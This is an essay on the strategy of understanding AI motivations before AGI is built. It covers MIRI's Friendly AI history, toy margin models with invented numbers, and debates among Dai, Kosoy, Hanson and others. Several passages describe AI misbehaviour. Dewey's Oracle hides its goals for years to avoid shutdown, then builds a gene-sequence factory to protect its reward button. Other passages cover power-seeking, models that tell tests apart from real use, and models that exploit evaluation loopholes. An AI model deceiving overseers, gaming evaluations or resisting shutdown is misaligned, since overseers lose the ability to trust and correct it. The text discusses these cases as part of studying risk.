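# The race to understand advanced AI before it is built

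## What it means to race to understand AI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some researchers who study the risks of AI expect that somebody will build it whether or not anyone understands by then what it will try to do. So they are trying to learn how an AI's motivations arise, and how to set them, before the first AGI exists. This is the understanding-first strategy, which its supporters often describe as a race.

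It is somewhat unclear what counts as AGI. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) quotes two definitions from companies trying to build it. OpenAI's charter uses the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. DeepMind researchers define "competent AGI" as a system that only has to match the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Someone who uses DeepMind's definition should probably expect AGI sooner, and so expect less time to understand it before it is built.

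Understanding advanced AI before it is built matters because some mistakes may leave nobody able to correct them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out this argument in a talk at the University of Texas at Austin in September 2025. His argument concerns superintelligent agents, which are vastly better than humans at basically any cognitive task, a higher bar than AGI. He uses "dangerous input" to mean any situation where such an agent has an available course of action with a real chance of permanently disempowering humanity. Developers usually fix software by watching it fail and then repairing it, but this kind of failure would take away their power to repair anything. Knowledge that arrives afterwards is no use, so the system has to behave well the first time it meets a dangerous input. Carlsmith adds that nobody knows exactly how hard this is to achieve.

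Plenty of people who work on "AI alignment" are not in this race at all. Jha and colleagues separate three things that the phrase can mean:

- Task reliability: the system does what its users or developers want, for example by following instructions or making fewer false statements.
- Social judiciousness: the system, in the settings where people really use it, doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society.
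- Takeover avoidance: a highly capable future system doesn't steer the world towards outcomes that people would reject.

Of the three aims, only avoiding takeover has the kind of deadline that makes it a race. A researcher who studies racial bias in face recognition can examine an existing system, which may already be hurting people. The aims can also conflict. Someone worried about misinformation wants language models to make fewer things up, but someone worried about takeover may object to that improvement unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes the systems more competent.

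Loss of control is also only one of the risks from AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. But it also describes a general problem much like the race, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so governments either act before they know much or wait and leave society exposed.

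### Capability, motivation and alignment

A system's capabilities are what it can do. Its motivations are what it tends to pursue across situations, whether or not anyone intended it to. Using the word "motivations" does not imply that the system feels anything.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference between what an agent can do and what it will do with an office worker who could embezzle money from an employer. Access to the accounts makes the worker capable of theft, but whether the worker takes the money depends partly on what the worker wants and partly on security, law and the chance of getting caught. Carlsmith asks his audience to make the same distinction for AI. A person can think it very unlikely that AI will ever be able to overpower humanity and still agree that, if it could, the outcome would depend on its motivations and on what stood in its way.

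There is an argument that the wrong motivations could be dangerous even when they look harmless. Power makes many goals easier to reach, so agents with very different goals might all seek it, an idea usually called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith thinks the argument needs more conditions than people often give it. The AI has to plan coherently and understand the world well enough to see how power would help it. It also has to care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. A person who wants a cup of coffee within five minutes gains nothing by running for president. Finally, the AI's options and the penalties it faces have to make seeking power worthwhile. He worries that ordinary commercial incentives will produce the planning and the long-range goals by default, since both are useful for many tasks.

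Understanding an AI's motivations would have to include more than knowing that it is generally helpful. Researchers would want to know whether it cares about outcomes at all, how far into the future it cares about them, and what it does when a shortcut to power becomes easy.

In this race, alignment means giving a system the motivations its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They note that the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. An AI could therefore match its developers' intentions perfectly and still be misaligned with everyone else's.

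### Why the code doesn't reveal the motivations

In ordinary software, programmers can read the instructions that other programmers wrote. If a bank's program refuses payments from empty accounts, a line of its code makes it do so. An AI's goals aren't written in a line like that, which makes them harder to read.

The way developers make today's general-purpose AI models explains why they don't understand how the models work. Bengio and colleagues explain that these models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. Over weeks or months, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance when it makes mistakes. In a network that processes images, the early layers may end up detecting edges and the deeper ones faces,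 even though nobody wrote rules for detecting either.

The source code of a neural network mostly describes the network's structure and how to train it. It reveals very little about what the model learned, which is stored in the weights. A developer can print out every weight, but the result is an enormous list of numbers, none of them labeled as a goal. Researchers hope to make sense of these numbers through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model rather than what it outputs.

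The obvious alternative is to watch the model's behaviour, which helps, but several motivations can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers train a model by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The model might come to pursue true answers, or answers that raters believe. As long as the raters catch every error, both motivations produce the same outputs and earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favour one over the other. The difference appears only later, when the model answers a question that no rater can check. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data and then carries it over wrongly to new situations.

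Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes a good result on a pre-release test weaker evidence of what the model will do once it is released.

### Two senses of racing

To race can mean to go as fast as possible or to try to beat other people. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, shows why the difference matters. In a short post there, Wei Dai criticised the early AI safety field for making a race to build a safe AI its main plan. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, disagreed strongly. She wrote that people do need to race to build a friendly AI before someone builds an unfriendly one, and that they should also try to ban the unfriendly kind.

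Another commenter replied that this repeated OpenAI's mistake. The need for a friendly AI to come first doesn't mean that building one should get more resources than any other plan. The commenter thought OpenAI had drifted from making sure AGI benefits humanity to wanting to build it itself.

Kosoy's reply contains the distinction. By racing she meant getting there as fast as possible, and she did not mean getting there before other people. Her race was cooperative and OpenAI's was adversarial. She also had a different destination in mind, namely a real solution to the alignment problem, where OpenAI was in her view heading for superintelligence with methods that could not solve it. (A third participant found it hard to picture a speed race without competitors and suggested climbing as a better metaphor.)

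A race's goal seems to matter at least as much as the racers' attitude towards other people. A group could be friendly towards its rivals, share everything with them, and still hurry to build a system that nobody understands. Kosoy's version is an understanding-first race because she wants to speed up the growth of knowledge.

Her version is also compatible with slowing everybody else down. Kosoy pointed out that she had signed the statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Kosoy granted that technical research and governance work may compete for the same resources. She wanted both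 anyway, because each has diminishing returns and because, in her view, even very successful governance would only give the research more time.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents a safety argument for racing against rivals. If unaligned AI could destroy humanity past a certain level of ability, companies that care about alignment might want to reach that level before companies that don't. The essay treats this argument as academic for now, since nobody knows how to align AI. If someone worked it out, the best outcome would be for everyone to cooperate in using the solution, and the second best would be for the careful companies to win.

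Most talk of an "AI race" is about gaining an advantage over a competitor or another country, and less about alignment. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, defines "AGI racing" as the view that it is in the self-interest of major actors, especially powerful nations, to speed up their AI development to build AGI before competitors. The paper argues that this view underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives. AI Impacts, a research group, writes on its blog that people can act as though they are in a race even when speed wouldn't benefit a selfish person. It compares this to a group of champions playing chess very hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

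### The margin

Some simple notation shows how the two kinds of racing interact. Let C be the date on which anyone first builds AGI, and let U be the date on which people understand its motivations well enough. The margin is

M = C − U

and it is positive if understanding comes first. Researchers who hurry to understand AI are trying to make U earlier. Companies that hurry to beat one another make C earlier, which shrinks the margin, and it doesn't matter which of them wins, because C is the date on which *anyone* succeeds.

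Now take a piece of research that brings U forward by *a* months. Some of what it teaches may also help people to build more capable systems, and so bring C forward by *b* months. The new margin is

(C − b) − (U − a) = M + (a − b)

so the research helps if *a* is larger than *b* and does harm if *b* is larger than *a*. The gain in capability that results from safety research is its spillover, and cases of it since 2022 have given researchers a reason to worry about the size of *b*.

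Nobody knows what M is. To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, let M follow a normal distribution with a mean of −24 months and a standard deviation of 24 months. The best guess is then that understanding arrives two years too late, though it could arrive much earlier or later than that. The margin is positive only if M is more than one standard deviation above the mean, which has a probability of about 16%.

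| Invented case | a (months) | b (months) | Mean of M | Chance that understanding comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new research | 0 | 0 | −24 | about 16% |
| Small spillover | 6 | 2 | −20 | about 20% |
| Large spillover | 6 | 8 | −26 | about 14% |

The safety research in the last two rows is equally good, gaining six months of understanding in each case. Only the spillover determines whether the world ends up better or worse off. Around these values, a month of net gain is worth roughly one percentage point. Slowing the builders down helps in the same way as speeding up the research. If C were delayed by 24 months while safety work continued at its usual pace, the chance would be 50%.

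The value of gaining a few months depends heavily on the starting point. If the mean were −120 months, with the same standard deviation, the chance would be below one in a million, even after a net gain of four months. This is close to the situation that worries Dai, who thinks alignment may not be solvable in time without a long pause in AI development. On that view, research that moves U by a few months barely changes the chance, and the main question is whether anyone can move C by years.

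The formula leaves out partial understanding by treating U as a single date, before which people know too little and after which they know enough. One reply in the thread under Dai's post suggests asking instead whether people understand things well enough to take a particular step, which would give U a different value for each step. The understanding needed to let a system write software under supervision could arrive years before the understanding needed to let it run a power grid alone. A world that misses the later date by a month is also presumably better off than one that misses it by a decade. The thread also raises the possibility that it will never be fine to build an AI more capable than humanity, in which case neither U nor the margin exists.

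The other omission is whether the people who build AGI will use what is known. The company that gets to AGI first may ignore published research, or find it too slow or too expensive to apply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the builders would use it half the time, regardless of the size of the margin. The 16% chance that understanding comes first then becomes an 8% chance that it comes first and the builders use it. The research with small spillover would raise that to about 10%. Persuading builders to use the knowledge three times out of four, with no new research, would raise it to about 12%. If persuasion only moved them from 50% to 55%, the figure would be about 9%, and the research would be the better choice.

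## 2000 to 2012: Building a safe AI before someone builds an unsafe one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first Yudkowsky wanted to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that an AI much more intelligent than people would have good values by default. By about 2003 he had decided that this was wrong and that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal. The Institute then turned to working out how to give an AI good motivations, so that someone, quite possibly the Institute itself, could build such an AI before anyone built an advanced AI that lacked them.

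In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) define "Friendly AI" as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while it improves itself. They say that promoting Friendly AI is the Institute's primary approach to the risk. For a longer overview, they refer readers to Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In a draft of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) begins by warning that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

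### Why the theory had to come early

People need energy and materials to survive, and an AI might use both for something else. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine superintelligent AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If such an AI could serve its goals better by spending the energy on something other than keeping people alive, people would probably die, even if the AI didn't dislike anybody. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It would seek the resources that people depend on, and it would recognise that people were a threat to its goal because they wanted to keep those resources.

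Daniel Dewey worked on the same problem at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that Bostrom directed. Andersen reports in *Will humans be around in a billion years or a trillion*, a 2013 article for Aeon magazine, that Dewey was a software engineer at Google when he wrote a paper on motivation selection in intelligent agents, or how to choose what such agents will pursue. He sent it to Bostrom unasked, and a year later he had a job in Oxford. He told Andersen that "the strong realisation of most motivations is incompatible with human existence". For example, a superintelligence that wanted huge solar panels might tear the Earth apart to make them, giving people as little thought as builders give an ant colony.

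The word "strong" is important there, since a modest goal like Carlsmith's cup of coffee gives an agent little reason to seek power. Developers also don't pick motivations at random, so someone could agree with Dewey about *most* motivations and still expect careful developers to end up with one of the exceptions. The Institute answered that human values are extremely complicated and that people can't see the complexity by looking inward, so a goal that sounds good will probably leave out something important. In Andersen's example, an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness concludes that the best method is to keep everyone on non-lethal doses of heroin.

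If the argument so far is right, any team building a powerful AI has to solve the problem of general ability, but a team that wants the AI to be safe also needs a theory of motivation. If two equally good teams started at the same time, the one that ignored safety would therefore finish first.

Around 2010 a commenter on LessWrong concluded from this that making an AI friendly would take longer than making the first powerful one, so anybody who worked on friendliness before ability was unlikely to win. Another commenter replied that different people could do the two jobs. If Yudkowsky finished the theory of friendliness just as somebody else finished the AI, they might be able to combine their results.

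Either way, the theory has to be ready by the time the ability is. Let A be the number of years until somebody can build AGI, F the number of years that the theory takes, and s the number of years that people wait before starting on it. The margin is then

M = A − (s + F)

and the latest safe time to start is A − F years from now. Yudkowsky and colleagues didn't claim to know A. They wrote that nobody could have much confidence that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, and that nobody could rule out unforeseen advances either. Uncertainty of this kind is a reason to start early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 60, and that F is 30. Starting immediately gives a positive margin in two cases out of three. Waiting for 20 years leaves only one.

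They also thought people might have little time to catch up at the end. An AI that could do AI research would improve itself. If the software turned out to be the hard part, cheap hardware might by then be plentiful enough to run many fast copies of the AI. They acknowledged that diminishing returns would slow its improvement and that the speed was hard to estimate, but they expected it would probably be high.

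The alternative was to make A larger by restricting AI. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested global regulation of dangerous new technologies. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that a well-designed AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks, and that these benefits, along with the competitive advantages of having AI, would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce.

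This seems like the weakest step of the argument. A treaty that some countries break can still slow AI development, and the paper doesn't estimate how many years it might gain. In the invented example, a treaty that added 15 years to A would make the margin positive in all three cases if work on the theory started immediately. The Institute's 2010 paper does include methods for international cooperation in its list of research worth starting, and it mentions the danger of an arms race won by whoever gives up the most safety for speed.

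### What the theory was supposed to provide

Yudkowsky and colleagues thought they might be able to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, including how it would rewrite itself, though not that its plans would succeed. They used Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as an example. Somebody who inspected the program might have been able to confirm that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, even though nobody could have proved that it would beat Garry Kasparov.

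People trying to build a safe AI wanted something as strong as a guarantee because the AI might rewrite itself. An AI can learn from a failed plan and try another, but an AI that is improving itself might make a million changes to its own code, and none of them can be catastrophic. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's motivations, the chance that the motivations would survive all million changes would be about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require reducing the risk from each change to about one in a hundred million, which testing alone could hardly establish.

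The AI itself might help keep its goals stable. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so he would probably refuse a pill that would make him want to. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected most goals to be stable for the same reason, as long as the AI could correctly predict what a change would do to it. So they wanted to choose, from all the possible minds, one that preferred to be Friendly, rather than add a conscience to an AI that wanted something else.

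They did not want to freeze the AI's values, though. An AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be trying to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI could learn human values by observing people and asking questions. They also suggested that it might do what people would tell it to do if they knew more, thought faster and could reflect on themselves better.

All this assumes that somebody can look at an AI and find its goal, which nobody can reliably do with a modern neural network. In a comment on the LessWrong post *What just happened a retrospective of AI alignment*, an early contributor to the Institute's style of mathematics sees little connection between that work and aligning the AIs that companies are developing now. A defender of the work answers in the same thread that physics also looked hopelessly messy before Newton. That is a fair reason to keep looking for a simple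 theory of intelligence, but it isn't much evidence that one exists or that anyone would find it in time.

### Who would own the result

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Institute had overlooked politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accepts that the breakthrough ideas will come from individual researchers, many of whom will want AI to serve everybody. But he argues that wealthy organisations will get hold of these ideas by hiring the researchers, buying the work, reading it once it is public or, in the case of governments, seizing it. He expects the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks, so corporations will give them values that serve profit, and governments will give them values that serve political and military power.

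He also thought the Institute's guidelines were too vague to stop this. They left programmers or the AI to decide what terms such as "valid" and "good" meant, so an organisation could interpret them however it liked. The Institute's definition of friendliness, as he understood it, could only be applied by an AI that was already superintelligent, so until then the programmers were free to choose the values that guided its learning. He wanted a strong public movement, laws and an agency to monitor AI development.

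In the documents Hibbard was criticising, the Institute had already said that it expected any regulations Congress adopted to be completely unworkable. It also considered them unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most able to handle the problem of Friendliness. Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals. The Institute then asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he wrote one.

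Hibbard's argument seems stronger. Researchers may be able to solve a problem but have an employer who won't let them spend time on it, and he was right about who would own the computers. His objection gives a reason to doubt that the organisation that builds AGI would use the theory. The theory could still help a regulator, who also needs to know what to require.

### Learning from theory or from early systems

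Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI himself, objected in 2010 that the Institute had the order of work wrong. He thought a good theory of how advanced AIs behave would come from building early ones and experimenting on them. In 2003, during the argument over Hibbard's critique, he had noticed that much of the disagreement depended on how quickly people expected AI to take off.

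The economist Robin Hanson made the same point when he debated Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden local takeover, in which one small team's AI improves so fast that within hours to months it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thinks this is unlikely. In 2017, he argued that the rest of society has little reason to work on AI control so early unless it expects a foom or wants the present generation to keep tight control over all later generations.

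He starts from the example of companies and governments, which are already more powerful than individuals, and in his view smarter, yet mostly stay under control. Law, competition, social norms and politics are the main controls, and they don't require outsiders to understand an organisation's inner motivations. A firm that loses control of its AI also loses money, so it has its own reasons to be careful. If AIs start out weak and improve gradually, it will be much easier to learn how to control them once real ones exist, and people can use the friendlier ones to help.

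This changes the calculation about starting dates, because F is no longer fixed. Suppose weak early systems exist for the last ten years before AGI. If experimenting on those systems lets researchers work three times as fast, they can do all 30 years of work on the theory in that decade, and starting early gains nothing. If experiments only double their speed, they have to do ten years of work beforehand. If AI goes from weak to overwhelming in a few months, they have to do nearly all of it beforehand. So much of the disagreement about early theory is about how long researchers will have for useful experiments and how much they can learn in that time.

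The Institute's side also replied that what people learned from a weak AI could be true of it but mislead them about a strong one. An unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it became powerful, since people would shut it down if it showed its real goals too early. Dewey gave Andersen an example. Suppose engineers build an "Oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and reward it by pressing a button whenever it gets an engineering problem right. They expect it to earn presses by solving problems, but its goal is to get as many presses as possible over the entire future. It behaves extremely well for years, and people trust it with more and more information. Then one day it supplies a gene sequence for a medicine that is really a tiny factory under its control. It uses the factory to protect the button from threats, and people are among the biggest.

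The example shows that experiments can mislead, though it assumes an AI that can plan a deception over many years and never make a revealing mistake. Hanson would expect weaker and clumsier deceivers to appear first. Events since then have partly matched his expectation, because researchers now have many capable but limited systems to study. But Bengio and colleagues reported that recent models tend to tell tests apart from real use, which is an early form of the problem Dewey described.

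Muehlhauser and Bostrom also doubted that a builder's own interests would be enough to make AI safe. They wrote that economic incentives favour speed over safety, and that scientific curiosity can too. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, recalled that scientists go ahead with a "technically sweet" idea and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Even a team that confined its AI would probably have less cautious rivals close behind. Muehlhauser and Bostrom answered Hanson's complaint about controlling later generations by arguing that people willing to be replaced would still have to work hard to ensure that something worthwhile replaced them. Otherwise the successor might be a mass of computers calculating the decimals of pi.

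### Whether the Institute made things worse

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked in 2012 whether the Institute's work might itself raise the risk. He thought an AI built to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would still be extremely dangerous, because its designers could easily have made a mistake. He preferred AI that works as a tool, like a map program that suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. If such AI was possible, people working on independent, goal-directed AIs might be helping to create the danger they feared.

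Dewey's Oracle partly answers this, since a system that only gives answers can still do harm if it has goals of its own and people act on what it tells them. But Dewey assumed the system had a goal, while Karnofsky hoped for one without any. Muehlhauser and Bostrom listed it as an open problem whether anyone could build an advanced AI that answers questions but lacks the dangerous abilities of a superintelligent agent.

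Another defence of the Institute's plan, from a participant in the discussion of *What just happened a retrospective of AI alignment*, is that it "failed gracefully" because the first step was to solve the theory, and a group that gets stuck on theory doesn't build anything. That makes the plan much safer than putting a lot of money and computing power into systems that nobody understands, provided the group can tell whether it has solved the theory.

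The Institute may have sped up AI by getting other people interested in it. Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, cites an account in which Shane Legg first heard of AGI at a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. A commenter replied that giving talks and making introductions was a separate decision from trying to build Friendly AI. DeepMind took a very different technical direction, and its founders probably didn't see the Institute as a competitor.

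The commenter's distinction seems right, but it only defends the research. People who heard about the danger of AGI also learned that AGI might be possible and extremely important. This attracted some of them to safety research and others to building AGI, so talking about the danger probably made both dates in the margin earlier. Nobody knows which date moved further, since nobody knows when Legg and his colleagues would have started without Yudkowsky.

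### Whether it should have been the main plan

Dai had doubts about the plan early on. In 2004 he suggested that the Institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and preparing for intelligence amplification (making people more intelligent). He later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they were old enough to do the research.

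In 2025 Dai returned to the argument. He expected defenders of the plan to reply that nobody in 2013 knew how hard alignment was, so it was worth trying in case it turned out to be easy. He still thinks the plan was bad. A small team could easily miss what he calls "illegible" safety problems, which the people in charge don't recognise as problems. The team would rely on its own answers to unsolved questions in philosophy, with perhaps one philosopher to check them. It would expose the whole world to a risk that most people had never agreed to, and a few of its members could end up with enormous power. He even says that MIRI might well have destroyed the world if Yudkowsky's ideas had *almost* worked, so it was lucky that they were far from working.

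One commenter thought a team could guard against this by checking its solution three or four times and building nothing if the solution failed. Dai answered with an example from cryptography. Some codes had published proofs of security that other experts had every reason to check for flaws, yet years passed before anyone found that the proofs relied on false assumptions. Friendly AI is a much harder problem, and a small team working quickly and in secret wouldn't have those outside experts (MIRI later made much of its research private by default). The commenter replied that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure if they state their assumptions carefully. Dai said he would worry less if thousands of world-class researchers had examined the solution over years or decades, but a race doesn't leave time for that.

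People who were around at the time disagree about how literally to take the plan. Dai first described it as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", then changed this to "world-altering" after others objected. He also cites an old statement that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating the AI. If MIRI mainly meant to supply a theory for others to use, Dai's complaints about a small team seizing power are much weaker, but Hibbard's complaint about powerful organisations is somewhat stronger.

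In the toughest reply to Dai, a commenter accepted most of his complaints but argued that they apply to everybody. Somebody will eventually build superintelligence, he argued, and whoever does will improvise the philosophy, miss hidden problems and put the world at risk without its consent. An international project might be more democratic, but he didn't expect it to end any better. He also doubted that breeding geniuses would help, because he thought existing geniuses had done more for unsafe AI than for safe AI, and that more of them would speed up both AGI and the theory.

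Dai concludes that people should try to pause or slow down AI to gain time to work these things out. Kosoy replied that even very successful governance only gains time for research, so the two disagree less than it seems. If a ban lasted fifty years and nobody worked on the theory, people would know no more about an AI's motivations at the end than at the start. Dai and Kosoy do disagree about whether hurrying to build a Friendly AI should have come before persuading other people to stop. MIRI has since moved towards Dai's position, and in 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

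## 2009 to 2017: The first models of the race

Dai and Kosoy disagreed in 2025 about whether to speed up the theory or slow everybody else down, but the question is much older. While the Singularity Institute was still working on Friendly AI, people in and around it began building simple models of the race. They wanted to know whether faster progress in general would help, when a researcher's work would help most, and how much safety competing teams would give up for speed.

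### Which knowledge should come first

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at the Institute, wrote about "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing knowledge that reduces risk faster than knowledge that increases it. They wanted researchers to solve the philosophical, scientific and technical problems of AI safety faster than the problems of capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe.

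The idea of differential intellectual progress broadened Bostrom's idea of differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces Bostrom's term to a paper he published in 2002. In a later version, quoted in *Differential technological development*, Bostrom recommends holding back dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up technologies that protect people from nature or from other technologies. "Intellectual progress" also includes new philosophical arguments and better political institutions, which "technology" leaves out if it only means useful inventions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) recommends philosophical sophistication, cosmopolitan attitudes and institutions for cooperation, partly because AI developers would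 take fewer risks if they were in less of an arms race.

Faster computers, better algorithms, larger datasets and discoveries about the brain could all help somebody build a safe AI, but this progress may not be neutral. Only a safe AI also has to wait for a theory of motivation, so an advance that helps equally with every part of the work can still bring an unsafe AI closer.

The obvious objection is that nobody can stop a technology that is possible, because somebody will eventually develop it. Bostrom doesn't accept this as a reason to give up, and the order can matter even if everything arrives in the end. If a laboratory is going to create a dangerous virus, it matters a great deal whether a vaccine already exists. (Much later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, explored when anyone could put the idea into practice.)

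Order is also only one reason to want slower development. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes wanting technologies to arrive in a particular order from wanting a technology to arrive gradually or later. The understanding-first strategy is mainly about order, while Hanson's hope that people will learn to control AI as it improves depends more on gradualness. A policy that helps with one may not help with the other.

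### Whether faster progress helps both sides equally

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that a world whose economy grew by 1% a year would be more likely than one growing by 4% to build Friendly AI before unsafe AI. He expected Friendly AI to need more mathematics and insight, with each discovery depending on earlier ones. He thought unsafe AI could be assembled from many pieces, so a richer world could have more people working on them at the same time and use computing power to make up for some missing insight. He preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035.

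The important distinction is between serial work, in which each step has to wait for the last, and parallel work, which people can divide among themselves. Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose the world does one unit of capability research a year at first, and the amount grows at a rate g. After t years, the total is

(exp(gt) − 1) / g

If AGI takes 100 units, it arrives after about 40 years with 4% growth and about 69 years with 1% growth. If a theory of motivation takes 50 years of serial work, no matter how many people contribute, the theory arrives about ten years too late with 4% growth and about 19 years before AGI with 1% growth.

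But suppose the theory is as easy to divide as capability research, starts with the same amount of work each year, and takes 120 units. It is then finished about four years late in the fast world and about ten years late in the slow one. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that slowing everything down equally delays the result without changing it. The commenter is right if both kinds of work divide equally well, so the case for slower growth depends on whether they do.

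Yudkowsky considered the reply that a richer world would have more money and more geniuses for Friendly AI. He answered that it would also have more of both for AI in general, and that most of them would work against Friendly AI. He wanted to know whether a good person should take or avoid the occasional chance to help the economy grow. He wasn't proposing that anybody try to wreck it, which he thought would be risky and have very little effect.

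Another commenter broke Yudkowsky's argument into a long list of claims, gave each no more than a 50% chance, and put the chance that they were all true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look impossible this way. Someone listing everything that supposedly had to happen before a moon landing might include unnecessary steps, leave out other routes, and treat claims as independent when the truth of one makes the next more likely. He was probably right about that, but the commenter's other objection, that the effect would be tiny even if the argument was sound, is harder to answer.

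Several people doubted the claim about serial work. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many mathematicians share work that looks naturally serial. Another thought that progress in computer chips might be more limited by serial steps than Friendly AI research, because the chip industry had plenty of money and Friendly AI research had hardly any. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* argues for the opposite effect, that economic progress should make work in any given area less parallel, which would help the projects that are hardest to divide. One answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, which asked where to find the argument, pointed to an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject it.

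Nobody seems to have measured how well either kind of work divides. Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible for the theory he had in mind, a mathematical account of how an AI could rewrite itself and keep its goals. It is less plausible for experiments on existing systems, because a hundred teams can test a hundred models at once. Parallel work also helps when nobody knows which approach is right. Suppose there are ten approaches, each takes ten years to try, and only one works. A single team could need a century, but ten teams would need a decade, because each approach still takes that long.

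Slower growth could also make people worse at handling AI. Some commenters expected a stagnant society to be more bitter and less cooperative, or more willing to gamble on a risky technology to restore growth. Others noted that a slower-growing world spends more years exposed to existing dangers, such as nuclear war.

### What the serial argument does to spillover

Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, applied the argument to safety researchers in *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022). He objects to people who defend their work by claiming that it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most such work does more harm than good.

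In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each and can't be sped up. Four researchers could work on these at the same time, so the theory takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. But if some research completed all 900 years of parallel work and also brought AGI forward by two years, the theory would be finished one year too late, because the long pieces would still take 25 years and AGI would be only 24 years away.

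This is compatible with the rule that research helps if it brings understanding forward by more months than it brings AGI forward. In Soares's example, the parallel work doesn't bring understanding forward at all, because the long pieces still finish last. The mistake he describes is counting how much alignment research gets done instead of how much sooner all of it will be finished.

In the toy model, the deadline falls within a year of when the theory would be finished, so losing two years decides whether it is ready in time. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would matter much less, and if it were ten years away, the theory would be late either way. In a reply to *A note about differential technological development*, one reader asked Soares for numbers. This reader wrote that almost everything people do affects when AGI arrives, but that other effects are often larger, such as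 those on the attitudes of the people who will develop it. Another reader warned that people can argue that a piece of research is good or bad, and will want to conclude that their own is good. That is a reason to distrust the usual defence, but it doesn't show that the defence is usually wrong.

### When a researcher's time does the most good

If the theory has to be worked out in many successive steps, somebody should start on it early. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2014 that this is only one consideration among several, and that most direct research on a distant risk is better done later.

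Ord's main reason was nearsightedness, his term for how people see a risk less clearly when it is further away. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safe might later find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought that specific research done immediately might easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

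Three other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early:

- Course setting, or finding out which direction to go in, because a change of direction does more good the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement, such as training or making an organisation more efficient, because there is more time to use the result.
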